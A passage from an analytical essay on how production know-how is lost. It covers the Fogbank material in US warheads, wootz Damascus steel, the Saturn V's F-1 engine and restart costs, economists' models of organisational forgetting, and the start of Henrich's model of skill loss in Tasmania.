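The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) interprets the audit differently. It argues that poor planning and incompetence among NNSA's managers mattered at least as much as a shortage of trained staff or modern buildings. Nuclear Watch New Mexico goes further and says that remaking Fogbank only needed some emphasis. Both organisations were answering people who used Fogbank to argue for new warheads and factories, so they had a reason to play down the loss of expertise,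 while their opponents had an equally strong reason to emphasise it.

The critics seem to be right about the delay itself. GAO observed that the new plant's late start matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly. The plant began work around the spring of 2006, and NNSA said that it had been producing good Fogbank since the spring of 2008. Relearning therefore took about two years from the start of operations. NNSA had originally allowed that much time, although it needed an emergency effort to finish within it. If the plant had started on time, engineers might have run into the impurity problem a year earlier and solved it before the warheads were due.

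However, the management problems do not account for the loss of know-how. Even a perfectly managed programme would have needed those two years, and somebody would have had to diagnose a fault without any clue from the records. GAO's task was to assess management, so it is unsurprising that it found problems there. The managers' worst mistake was to give up the substitute because NNSA had made Fogbank before, and that mistake also had a lot to do with the nature of the loss. NNSA's own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Unrecognised inputs are one reason it is wrong, and the hardest one to plan for.

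Fogbank did not cause every later problem with the W76. In mid-2009 the Navy was still waiting for refurbished warheads, and a campaigner at the Project on Government Oversight blamed Fogbank for the delay. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, was very sceptical, and his *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* discusses the alternative explanation, a problem with the arming, fuzing and firing system.

GAO's audit also covers a second material that NNSA could no longer make, a plastic in the B61 bomb. NNSA first planned to reuse the old plastic, but tests showed that it did not work properly under certain conditions. NNSA then tried to develop a better plastic, which added $11 million to the cost, but never produced one that held its shape. The programme went ahead without recovering any know-how because US Strategic Command, which sets the military requirements, agreed to drop the requirement that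 the old plastic had failed. That requirement dated from the 1960s and no longer reflected how the armed forces would use the bomb. NNSA then took old plastic from other B61s that it was dismantling, and it needed less because the number of bombs to refurbish had fallen by about two-thirds. Reusing old material in this way can make up for lost know-how only while the supply lasts.

### Whether the same thing could happen again

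According to The War Zone, Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, told Congress in March 2020 that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had in some cases not produced at scale since 1993, and she cited Fogbank as a warning. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) reports that NNSA had identified 66 risks across the supply chains of its 11 key explosives products. The Army's Holston plant, NNSA's main supplier of some materials, had delivered some of those materials below specification.

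One part of this sounds like Fogbank. NNSA's documents list several properties of a raw explosive that are "difficult to specify", including its purity, particle size and surface area. The next stage, in which workers mix the explosive with a plastic binder, also has properties that are hard to specify, such as how evenly the binder spreads. But the makers already know that these properties matter, and they test the material after every production step. Their difficulty is stating the requirements exactly and finding a supplier who can meet them. Many of the other problems GAO describes are more ordinary, such as facilities that date from the Second World War, or competition for Holston's output from weapons for Ukraine.

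This is only partly reassuring, because a list of identified risks can't include an input that nobody has recognised. NNSA's practice of stockpiling at-risk materials is probably better protection, since a stockpile preserves everything in the material, including things nobody has noticed.

Better records would address a different part of the problem. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, long closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented each process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes how staff there still rely on those documents. The laboratory has also built Terrier, an AI search tool that covers more than two million weapons documents. Its staff had calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the whole archive. A tool like this might have saved the Fogbank team some time if the original makers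 had kept more records, but it could have found the impurity only if somebody had measured it for another reason and filed the result.

### How the pattern forms in Damascus steel

The craft of making wootz Damascus steel is much older, and it may also have ended because of an unrecognised input, which metallurgists took about two centuries to identify. Damascus blades have a pattern of pale swirls on a nearly black background. In one type, the pattern comes from layers of different steels that a smith has welded and folded together. Wootz Damascus, the type whose technique was lost, is made from a single ingot.

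Steelmakers in India made wootz, a fairly pure iron with about 1.5% carbon, by melting it in closed crucibles to form ingots of about 2.3 kilograms. Traders shipped the ingots to Damascus, where smiths forged them into swords. The best blades date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the last ones with high-quality patterns were probably made around 1750.

In 1998 a metallurgist, a bladesmith and a retired steel executive offered an explanation of both the pattern and its disappearance. They were Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*. On their account, the pattern forms in stages:

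1. As the ingot solidifies, branching crystals grow through it. Certain impurities collect between the branches.
2. Forging flattens these impurity-rich regions into thin sheets that lie parallel to the blade's surface.
3. The smith heats the steel repeatedly, each time to a temperature 50 to 100°C below the point at which all its iron carbide (a hard compound of iron and carbon) would dissolve. Small carbide particles dissolve and larger ones survive.
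4. The impurities seem to help the particles in the sheets to outgrow their neighbours. As the steel cools, carbon collects on the survivors. After six to eight rounds of heating, the carbide lies in distinct bands, usually 0.03 to 0.07 millimetres apart.
5. The smith grinds the blade at a slight angle to the bands, then polishes and etches it. The bands show up white against the dark steel.

Verhoeven and his co-authors had not established exactly how the impurities favour some particles over others, but they were more confident about which impurities work. Vanadium and molybdenum are the most effective, and chromium, manganese and niobium also help. As little as 40 parts per million of vanadium is enough, or 40 grams in a tonne of steel.

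The researchers found this out partly by luck. One of the raw materials for their trial ingots was Sorel metal, a commercial iron made from ore mined near the St Lawrence River in Canada. It contained a few hundred parts per million of vanadium. For a while they too apparently depended on an ingredient they hadn't recognised, but they could have their steel analysed in a laboratory, which the smiths of Damascus could not.

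The next question was whether old blades contain these elements. Museums rarely let anyone cut up a Damascus sword, so samples are scarce. A collector, Henri Moser, had once given four swords to a researcher named Zschokke, who published a study of them in 1924, and a museum in Berne provided pieces of the same swords for new tests. One proved to be a different kind of steel, with too little carbon to form the carbide bands. The team analysed the other three along with four more old blades:

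| Blade | Vanadium (parts per million) | Manganese (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Zschokke sword 7 | 145 | 150 |
| Zschokke sword 9 | 50 | under 100 |
| Zschokke sword 10 | 270 | 300 |
| "Old B" | 40 | 100 |
| Figiel | 40 | 200 |
| Voigt | under 10 | 500 |
| Persian-style knife | 60 | 100 |

Six of the seven blades have at least 40 parts per million of vanadium, though two only just reach that level. The Voigt blade has hardly any, but it has plenty of manganese, and experiments had produced bands with only 200 parts per million of manganese. The results therefore fit the theory, but they are not a very demanding test of it, because it accepts any of several elements rather than requiring vanadium. All seven blades had the bands, so the analyses cannot show that old blades without a pattern lacked the impurities.

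Old, partly forged steel gives more direct evidence. *The Continuing Study of Damascus Steel* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 2004) reports experiments on bars about three centuries old from the armoury at Alwar in India. *Damascus Steel Revisited*, by Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues, describes how Pendray forged an old bar from an Indian armoury further and the typical Damascus pattern appeared. So a modern smith can produce the pattern when he starts with the right steel. In the same paper, Verhoeven and colleagues compared blades from slowly and quickly cooled ingots, and the results again supported their account of how the bands form.

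### Why the craft could end while smiths kept working

To make a patterned blade, a smith needed both the right ingot and a way to forge it without cracking it. Wootz with good patterns is high in phosphorus, which makes the steel crack when a smith hammers it hot. Smiths in Paris tried to forge wootz ingots in the early nineteenth century and failed. Verhoeven and colleagues prevent the cracking by packing the ingot in iron scale and heating it for 10 to 12 hours at 1100 to 1200°C, which leaves a rim of nearly pure iron that holds the brittle interior together under the hammer. The old bar that Pendray reforged had been through a similar treatment, so at least some early smiths knew the technique, though the Parisians apparently did not.

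The rim also hides the pattern until the smith grinds it off, which takes skill. He could teach his apprentices the heat treatment and the grinding, and he probably kept both secret from everyone else. But he could not teach them to choose an ingot with enough vanadium, because it looks exactly like one with too little.

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that for generations the ingots all came from ore with the right impurities. Then the ore ran out, or smiths could no longer get it. They kept using the technique they had been taught, but the patterns stopped appearing. Smiths had no reason to teach a technique that no longer worked, so the last people who knew it died without passing it on. If suitable ore later returned to the market, nobody was left who knew how to use it.

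On this theory, the smiths of Damascus first lost an ingredient they didn't know mattered. The skill they could teach then died out because it was useless without that ingredient. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention argument, people lose a skill because they stop practising it, but here even daily practice would not have saved the craft.

They may also have been slow to notice. The 1998 paper estimates that only a small fraction of Indian crucible steel ever became well-patterned blades, because ingots that will not form a pattern are easy to make. A smith used to failure might have blamed a bad year on luck or his own mistakes.

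### Other explanations

The change of ore is still a hypothesis. Verhoeven and his co-authors say that one could test it by measuring these elements in the Indian ores that steelmakers used, but they had no such data. They base it on the composition of the blades and because a change of ore would explain why a working technique stopped working.

Central Asia was also a major producer of crucible steel, according to *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000), which describes a workshop at the ancient city of Merv, in Turkmenistan, and finds of crucibles at various sites in Uzbekistan. If smiths could still buy this steel in the eighteenth century, and if it formed patterns, then the loss of one group of Indian mines would not have been enough to end the craft and the theory is wrong, though neither condition is certain.

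A simpler possibility is that demand fell. Firearms were displacing swords during the same period, and a smith with few buyers has little reason to train apprentices, whatever ore he uses. Secrecy would have made this worse, because each workshop's methods would have been lost when it closed. These explanations could all be true. The analyses of the blades show why the pattern depended on the ore, but they don't show that a change of ore ended the craft.

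Researchers also disagree about whether the know-how stayed lost for as long as people say. *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* says that Pavel Anosov, a Russian metallurgist, replicated Damascus steel in the nineteenth century. But Verhoeven and colleagues list his work among the published methods that modern smiths have been unable to use to reproduce the blades. The dispute doesn't settle why. Anosov's steel may not have matched the old blades, or he may have succeeded with ore that happened to contain the right impurities, in which case his readers could have followed his instructions faithfully and still failed.

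Two other metallurgists, Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby, proposed their own method in the 1980s and described it in *Scientific American* in 1985. Verhoeven challenged them in 1987, and Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven* presents their exchange as a jousting match. According to Verhoeven's own account, published by Iowa State University, a blade made by the rival method lacked the surface pattern, and its carbide particles had the wrong size, shape and alignment. Verhoeven was not a neutral judge, but there is stronger evidence for his side: his team published a full procedure, including the temperatures and impurities, and could repeat the result.

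### How close the modern blades come

Developing that procedure took a lot of trial and error. Pendray had worked on the problem for several years in his Florida shop, making hundreds of ingots in a home-made propane furnace, before he telephoned Verhoeven in 1988.

Under the 1998 paper's strict standard, a reproduction must match the old blades in surface pattern, internal structure and chemical composition. Pendray's blades match the best museum pieces in pattern and structure, and he could make them repeatedly. Composition is less straightforward, because in later work the team left out the phosphorus. This stopped the cracking and still produced excellent patterns, but the blades were easier to make because the steel was not quite the same. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a patterned sword, but a smith who had learned only the modern recipe could no more forge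 an original ingot than the Parisians could.

Many of the finest blades have a row of markings across them like the rungs of a ladder. Pendray's team produced this pattern in two ways, by cutting grooves into a nearly finished blade and by pressing them in with a die. The results were almost identical, so the team could not tell which method the early smiths had used.

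## What happens when production stops: the Saturn V and measured forgetting

The smiths of Damascus may have lost their craft while they were still practising it. Production usually ends more simply, because demand vanishes. When nobody will pay for a product any longer, its makers stop practising and stop training newcomers. Under a ban, by contrast, people may still want the product, as they probably would with frontier AI. When the last order ships, the makers can still do everything they could before. How much they can do decades later depends on what happens to their staff, tools and papers once there is no money to keep them together.

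The best-known example is the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Its first stage used five F-1 engines made by Rocketdyne, a Californian company. Robert Biggs, a lead development engineer on the F-1, described the work in a talk printed in *Remembering the Giants* (Fisher and Rahman, 2009). The five engines lifted a six-million-pound vehicle to a height of forty miles in two and a half minutes. Each had ten times the thrust of the largest engine then in production, and Biggs thought their size was the biggest challenge. Sixty-five F-1s flew between 1967 and 1973. NASA then turned to the Space Shuttle, which used very different engines, and nobody ordered another F-1.

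### The lost blueprints

According to a popular story, NASA lost or destroyed the blueprints for the Saturn V and could not now build another. Others claim that every document from the Apollo programme is still on file.

The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* is the better guide to the rocket as a whole because it draws on a search for the documents at the National Archives near Atlanta and at several NASA centres. The search found hundreds of thousands of pages at the National Archives, on microfilm and in boxes, but with considerable gaps, and nothing like a complete set at any of the sites. The article explains that a complete set never existed, because NASA bought the rocket from many contractors, who kept their detailed drawings, much as the makers of fighter aircraft do today. After a contract ended, the company had to keep the papers only if the contract required it. The contractors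 for the first and second stages did not share their documentation with each other.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because "blueprints" can mean several things. A factory needs separate drawings for the finished parts and the tools, as well as material specifications, calculations and assembly instructions. NASA did not lose the blueprints in the way the story suggests. It may well still have nearly everything it chose to keep, and the F-1's design documents have survived much better than most. But nobody ever compiled a full set of instructions for making a Saturn V, so "everything is on file" can be true only of the documents that people filed.

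Even complete drawings would have left out much of how the F-1 engines were made. The engineers of the 1960s worked to very tight deadlines, and they designed, made, tested and changed a part until it was good enough. Workers then built each engine largely by hand, with small adjustments that they did not always write down. One surviving engine has a misplaced hole in its injector, the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber. The driller started in the wrong place, moved over and finished the job. The engine would have flown that way, but a drawing of the injector does not show the mistake or the judgement that it was harmless.

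The engineers also did not fully understand some of what they had built. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant swirled faster and faster until the thrust oscillated violently. The team solved this by attaching short metal barriers to the injector. They found the layout by trial and error and never knew whether it was the best one, so later engineers who wanted to copy it could not look up the reason for it.

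### What went when the orders stopped

The tools were lost early. Building a Saturn V took equipment that had no other use, including jigs big enough to hold fuel tanks ten metres across. Once production ended, contractors wanted the floor space back, so they scrapped these tools either immediately or after storing them for a while. According to The Space Review, the tooling was gone by the mid-1970s. Anyone who wanted to build the rocket again would first have to design and make new tools.

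The supply network broke up as the contracts ended. Very few manufacturers had ever been able to make some of the parts. The forgings that helped hold the rocket down before launch, for instance, came from one of only two presses in the United States powerful enough to make them. Some materials also changed, because the firms that made plastics and alloys kept improving them for other customers.

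The skills of the welders and fitters were harder to keep than the tools, which could be stored in a warehouse. Before the Saturn V, an almost perfect weld was already very difficult over a few dozen centimetres. The lower stages needed such welds over several dozen metres, and the long runs distorted the huge cylinders. Boeing and the other contractors had to give experienced welders on-site classes in techniques used only for this rocket. Once there were no more stages to weld, there was no reason to hold the classes. The engines needed similar work, with thousands of welds in each one.

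Not all of this was worth keeping. Since the 1960s, manufacturers have adopted better alloys, new ways of welding and computer-controlled machines. The Space Review argues that a team building a new Saturn V wouldn't want or need the original blueprints, because it could make the parts lighter and stronger. That is a good argument for someone who wants a large rocket, but it wouldn't help someone who needed an exact copy, as the makers of Fogbank did.

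### How Rocketdyne tried to keep the F-1

NASA officials thought the engines might be useful again and treated them differently from the rest of the rocket. At the end of the programme, Rocketdyne ran the F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program, which produced twenty volumes on subjects including the injector, the valves and engine assembly. Its staff also taped interviews with the people who had designed and made the engines, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had picked up. NASA kept several complete engines in storage.

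The interviews were a sensible attempt to record what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but they could capture only what the interviewees had noticed and thought to mention. Nobody has since built an F-1 from the twenty volumes and the tapes, so there is no direct evidence of how good they are.

Around 1990 NASA was considering a return to the Moon, and in 1992 Rocketdyne did estimate what it would take to put the engine back into production, in an improved version called the F-1A. The company found 324 people with F-1 experience in engineering, quality control and manufacturing, of whom 248 still worked there and 76 had retired but were available. It put the cost of reactivating the production line at $315 million in 1991 dollars, about 18% of the $1.77 billion, also in 1991 dollars, that the original eight-year development had cost.

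That ratio could be too high or too low. Of the $315 million, $100 million was for four test engines and a spare, and without them the ratio falls to 12%. But the estimate apparently left out the special test stands, which NASA would have had to bring back into use. Rocketdyne also hoped to sell the engines, at about $15 million each for an order of forty or more, so it had a reason to make the restart look cheap. Even if the true cost had been twice the estimate, it would have been well under half of the engine's development cost.

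Rocketdyne also pointed to engines whose production it had already restarted. By its account, the Delta rocket's engines were out of production from 1968 until 1989, when it reopened the line. This is good evidence that a company can still make a rocket engine after two decades without producing it. But Rocketdyne went on making other engines in the meantime, so its staff kept most of their skills. Biggs, for example, spent nine years on the F-1 and then thirty-four on the Space Shuttle's main engine.

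### Taking an old engine apart

About twenty years later, NASA was designing a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, and thought it might again need large kerosene engines like the F-1. Nobody at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had real experience with engines that large. In 2012 a small group of engineers there asked to take an F-1 apart. According to NASA, most of the young engineers on the team were born after the last Saturn V flew. Their engine had been meant for Apollo 19, which NASA cancelled, and had sat in storage for over forty years.

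They first scanned the outside of the engine. A projector cast stripes onto the metal while two cameras recorded how the stripes bent, and small stickers on the surface let the software join the images into one three-dimensional model. They needed this model before they could open the engine, because the special tools for its bolts had disappeared. One bolt in the fuel pump needed its own adapter, so the team scanned the bolt and printed one from metal powder in less than half a day. They then took the engine apart down to its smallest components and scanned each one inside and out.

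The seals and gaskets took longer. The old ones had hardened or rotted, and plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that the team could not just order replacements. The engineers had to work out which modern materials would do the same job, which took a lot of chemistry.

Next they fired the engine's gas generator, a small rocket whose exhaust drives the pumps that feed the main chamber. *Blast from the Past* (Pearlman, 2013) describes how the team took one gas generator from an engine at Marshall and another from an engine that belonged to the Smithsonian museum in Washington. They made some new metal parts with a laser process, and on 10 January 2013 they ran a gas generator for twenty seconds. It produced about 31,000 pounds of force, and their instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the original tests. Retired Rocketdyne engineers who had worked on the F-1 advised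 the team.

This impressive work suggests that engineers can now learn much more from a specimen than they once could. A scan records the exact shape of every part and how the parts fit together, but not the order in which the welders worked or how they kept the metal from warping. The gas generator the team fired was also mostly old metal, and making it run again is much less than building complete engines every two months, as Rocketdyne did in the 1960s.

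Nobody went on to build one. Rocketdyne and its partner Dynetics proposed a modern version, the F-1B, whose combustion chamber and nozzle would have had 40 parts instead of 5,600. NASA stayed with solid-fuel boosters, and the Space Launch System first flew with them in 2022.

By the test for genuine loss, the F-1 was dormant in 1992, not lost, because Rocketdyne could name the people it would use to restart production and put a price on the job. It has been withering since. The 1992 price depended partly on those 324 people, and far fewer of them can be available now. An exact copy would probably need some new research, as the seals did. But nobody has asked for one, because other engines do the work, so the F-1 is best described as replaced. The Saturn V as a whole has been replaced too, but it is harder to say that it was ever dormant, because dormancy requires a known restart cost and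 Rocketdyne's study covered only the engine.

### What other restarts have cost

Aircraft makers have restarted enough production lines for us to judge whether Rocketdyne's estimate was reasonable. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler 1993), a study by the RAND research institute for the Pentagon, collected data on eleven programmes, mostly military aircraft. Companies had reopened some of these production lines and had drawn up plans to reopen the others.

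The restarts were much cheaper than the original programmes. Setting up production again took about 10% of the original one-time labour in the two cases with suitable records, the C-5 transport and the S-3 anti-submarine aircraft. This makes Rocketdyne's 18% look plausible, although the S-3 figures come from a proposal, so they are forecasts too. The first aircraft off a reopened line took on average about half as much production labour as the first one ever built, and it arrived one or two years sooner after the contract.

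Factories improve very quickly at first, so they reach half the original labour early in a production run. On average, the first aircraft after a restart took as much production labour as roughly the eleventh of the original run. In labour terms, a company that had built a large fleet went back almost to the beginning. It still had a correct set of drawings, working tools and an organisation that knew what could go wrong, so it avoided the worst troubles of a new programme. Costs fell more slowly the second time, perhaps because there were fewer mistakes left to correct.

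The contractors whom RAND consulted agreed that almost all of the loss happens within a year or two of closing the line. Birkler's statistics partly support them. The length of the gap explained little of the variation in labour per aircraft after production restarted, although it did seem to affect the one-time costs.

Keeping a production line ready to restart was cheap. The contractors agreed on a list of forty useful items to preserve and considered 26 of them essential. Only three of the essential items were expensive to store: assembly tools, master gauges and unusual machine tools. When the government cancelled the first version of the B-1 bomber, Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money storing special tools. The company estimated that this saved about $1 billion when the government later revived the aircraft.

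Few companies do this unless they are paid to. A manufacturer has little reason to store bulky tools for an order that may never come, and some have preferred to make sure an old line could not reopen and compete with their next product. So when demand disappears, people stop practising the work, and companies also lose the money and the motive to look after everything else.

### A formula for forgetting

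Economists have tried to measure how fast an organisation forgets. They start from the learning curve, which an aircraft engineer, T. P. Wright, described in 1936. He noticed that each doubling of the number of aircraft a factory had built cut the labour needed for the next one by about 20%. The original version counts all past production equally, however long ago it took place. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in 1990 by letting experience fade. In their version, experience changes from month to month like this:

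E(t+1) = d × E(t) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the organisation's stock of experience in month t, which economists measure in units of output, and q(t) is the number of units it makes that month. The number d is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If d is 1, nothing fades and the formula turns back into Wright's. The cost of making a unit then depends on experience:

unit cost = A × E^(−b)

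A is a constant, and b measures how strongly experience lowers the cost. Wright's 20% reduction corresponds to b = 0.32, because doubling E multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80.

Suppose a factory stands idle for a year. Since q is zero, its experience shrinks by the factor d twelve times over, to d^12 of what it was, and the cost of the next unit rises by the factor d^(−12b). The result depends heavily on d:

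- If d is 0.96, the factory loses 4% of its experience a month. After a year it has 61% left, and with b at 0.32 the next unit costs about 17% more than before.
- If d is 0.75, the factory loses a quarter of its experience a month. After a year it has 3% left, and the next unit costs three times as much.

The formula also implies that a factory that loses experience quickly has higher costs when it restarts but recovers sooner, because it has less experience to rebuild. At a steady rate of production, experience stops growing when each month's output just replaces what fades, which happens when E equals q/(1 − d). With d at 0.96, the stock settles at 25 months' worth of output, and with d at 0.75, at only four months' worth. If production returns to its old rate after the idle year, the costs of the factory with d at 0.75 are within about 1% of their old level twelve months later, while those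 of the factory with d at 0.96 are still about 9% above it.

The formula works badly for long gaps in production. With d at 0.96, it implies that a product should cost 23 times as much after twenty idle years, and the figure grows without limit. Nothing in Birkler's data looks like that. The restarted aircraft he studied needed less labour than the first ones built, which suggests that part of an organisation's experience fades quickly and the rest, in drawings and tools, hardly fades at all. Economists fitted the formula to factories that were still producing, so it is safest for gaps of a year or so.

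### Shipyards in the Second World War

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied their version to American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. These yards are often used as an example of learning, because the hours needed for each ship fell about eightfold. They also provide the most alarming estimates of forgetting. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes a summary by César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge spreads through economies, that puts the 1990 result at a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year.

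Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a better data set from the original documents in the National Archives. His estimates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month and says that a yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year, but that is true only at the top of the range. At 3% a month, a yard would still have 69% of its experience after a year.

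One reason for the difference is that yards sometimes switched from one type of ship to another, which raises the hours per ship for a while. Someone who treats all the ships as identical will mistake this increase for forgetting. Thompson's records let him account for such changes.

The estimates of learning had problems too. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson found that these estimates changed when he accounted for investment in the yards' equipment. Some of the apparent gain in productivity had also been achieved by sacrificing the ships' quality. Attributing these gains to experience makes the learning rate wrong, and can also distort the forgetting rate, which is estimated in the same calculation.

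If a factory's output is steady, it is almost impossible for economists to tell fast learning with some forgetting from slower learning with none, because both produce nearly the same costs. To see forgetting clearly, they need a producer whose output rose and fell a great deal.

### The Lockheed L-1011

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, was such a product. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at a rate that varied from four to 42 a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the company's own records of the labour that went into each aircraft, except for the last twelve.

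For the first 112 aircraft, the records look like a textbook learning curve. Labour per aircraft fell to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. It then rose for years, even though Lockheed kept building. Wright's formula, in which experience only grows, cannot produce that pattern. When Benkard allowed experience to fade, the unexplained variation in the data fell by more than three-quarters. His preferred estimate of d was 0.96.

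Benkard suggests that layoffs had a lot to do with this. When orders for airliners dried up in the mid-1970s, Lockheed let people go, and when orders came back it often could not rehire the same ones. Its contract with the machinists' union made things worse by giving senior workers the right to move into better jobs as these opened up, and to push out junior colleagues when the company cut staff. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten moves, each requiring somebody to be retrained. He notes that a company can forget in this way even if no individual forgets anything.

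He estimated b at 0.63, about twice Wright's value, so experience mattered more for the L-1011 than for a typical aircraft. With that value, an idle year would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by about 36%, rather than 17%.

In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, built in the same plants alongside the others. Benkard estimates from the records that only about 70% of the company's experience carried over to it, so the first of the new type took about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. This matters for restarts because few reproduce the old product exactly. Both the C-5 and the S-3, for instance, were due to come back as new models.

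Other economists think Benkard's explanation overstates the role of forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor. They examined costs around strikes, when the usual workers temporarily stopped building aircraft. At both companies, costs rose slightly and then quickly returned to normal. Managers had taken over on the production line during the strikes, which may have kept the organisation's knowledge in use.

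They then built a model of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 that included shortages of parts, strikes, and airlines' requests for parts from unfinished aircraft to repair grounded ones. The model closely matched actual costs without including organisational forgetting. A similar model of the L-1011 also left much less for forgetting to explain.

Benkard had considered a supply problem and rejected it because the 1977 strike came too early to explain the second peak in labour hours, which came with an aircraft that Lockheed finished in March 1980. But parts could still have run short when the company was trying to increase production quickly. Kleiner and his colleagues could not settle the matter either, because they had no records of Lockheed's shortages and had to use a substitute measure. The 4% a month is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for the L-1011.

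The table gives each estimate with the effect of an idle year, using Wright's b of 0.32 throughout so that the results are comparable.

| Study | Product | Experience lost per month | Left after an idle year | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 15–25% | 14–3% | 87–200% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 0–6% | 100–48% | 0–27% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 4% | 61% | 17% |

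Studies with better data have found less forgetting, at least for ships and airliners, but there is still evidence that it happens. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) studied ambulance companies with a method that separates the fading of individual skills from the departure of staff, and found a sizeable loss of skill. A manager might deal with fading skills by holding drills, but can only deal with departures by keeping people or replacing them.

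How much people forget also depends on the kind of task. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of interruptions in production, reports that people forget step-by-step procedures far more than continuous physical skills. This fits everyday experience, since few people forget how to ride a bicycle but many forget how to set a video recorder. The finding is encouraging for anyone who plans to restart a production line, because manuals and videotapes preserve the order of steps well.

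### What cost curves leave out

None of these estimates measures the loss of know-how in the strict sense, because they leave out producers that could no longer make the product. Benkard could measure forgetting at Lockheed because Lockheed kept delivering aircraft, and Birkler could compare labour hours because the companies had reopened their lines or were confident enough to propose doing so. A producer that tried to restart and failed, like NNSA with Fogbank in 2007, would have no cost per unit to report.

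The formula has the same limitation. A × E^(−b) gives a finite cost whenever E is above zero, so it can represent a product that has become very expensive but not one that people do not know how to make. It treats experience as a single quantity, but a factory that retains 95% of its experience might be missing the 5% without which nothing works. Labour records also do not separate hours of practice from hours of research, and the test for genuine loss depends on that difference.

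Birkler acknowledged that he had no information on restarting a product after its original maker had disappeared, beyond anecdotes suggesting it was still possible. In every case he studied, the rest of the aircraft industry was still operating, so the company could hire enough people who had the necessary skills or could learn them quickly. He warned that if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed, restarting a line might be much less practical than his figures indicated.

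## Too few practitioners: Tasmania and the population model

The aircraft makers in Birkler's study could hire from an industry that was still active, but some groups have had no outsiders to learn from. If only a few people practise a skill, it may decline from one generation to the next, even while they still want the product and keep making it. The best-known example is Tasmania. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) built a mathematical model to explain it.

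### What Tasmanians stopped making

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that is now under the Bass Strait. The rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and they stayed isolated until Europeans arrived about 10,000 years later. Henrich counts about 24 items in their toolkit at that time, including one-piece spears and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres away, on the other side of the strait, had nearly all of these as well as hundreds of more specialised tools.

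This difference alone does not prove that Tasmanians lost anything, because mainlanders may have invented some of their tools after the separation. The evidence varies a lot from item to item:

| Item | Evidence that earlier Tasmanians had it | What Europeans found |
|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Several sites, the oldest at least 18,000 years old | No mention of any |
| Fishing | Fish bones at sites from 8,000 years ago, gone by 3,800 years ago | Tasmanians refused fish when Europeans offered it |
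| Fitted winter clothing | Indirect: people survived the last ice age there, and wear on similar bone tools suggests that they were used for making clothes | Wallaby skins slung over the shoulders, with grease and ochre on bare skin |
| Nets, barbed spears, spear-throwers, boomerangs | Uncertain; they may never have had them | None |
| Fire-making | Not in question | Some groups probably could make fire, despite older reports that Tasmanians could not |

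The record for bone tools is the clearest. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools got slightly better over the same period, so the decline was not general.

The end of fishing would be a more serious loss. Fish probably supplied about a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate, second only to seals. But Everett Bassett argues that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not. He adds that his argument does not depend on fishing.

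Other archaeologists accept that Tasmanians gave these things up but think they had good reasons. Grease may have kept out the weather better than clothes, and hunting seals and seabirds may have been a better use of time than fishing. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived ten degrees further south in a similarly wet and windy climate and ate similar food. They had bows, seal nets, fishing spears and sewn clothing, and the Yahgan built durable bark canoes. The comparison is a good argument against blaming the climate, though it doesn't rule out some local reason for dropping a particular tool.

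### How a small population could lose a skill

Henrich's model assumes that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else. It follows a single skill, such as making bone tools, and gives each person a number for how good they are at it.

1. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one, the expert.
2. Most of them fall short. The most common result is a skill that is lower than the expert's by an amount a.
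3. Luck, mistakes and experiments scatter the results around that point, with a spread of b. Henrich uses a lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, which has a long tail on the high side, so a few learners turn out better than the expert. The tail also pulls the average up a little, to 0.577b above the most common result. The average learner is therefore a − 0.577b below the expert.
4. The expert was better than average to begin with, and by more in a larger group. With this distribution, the best of N people is above the average by about b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

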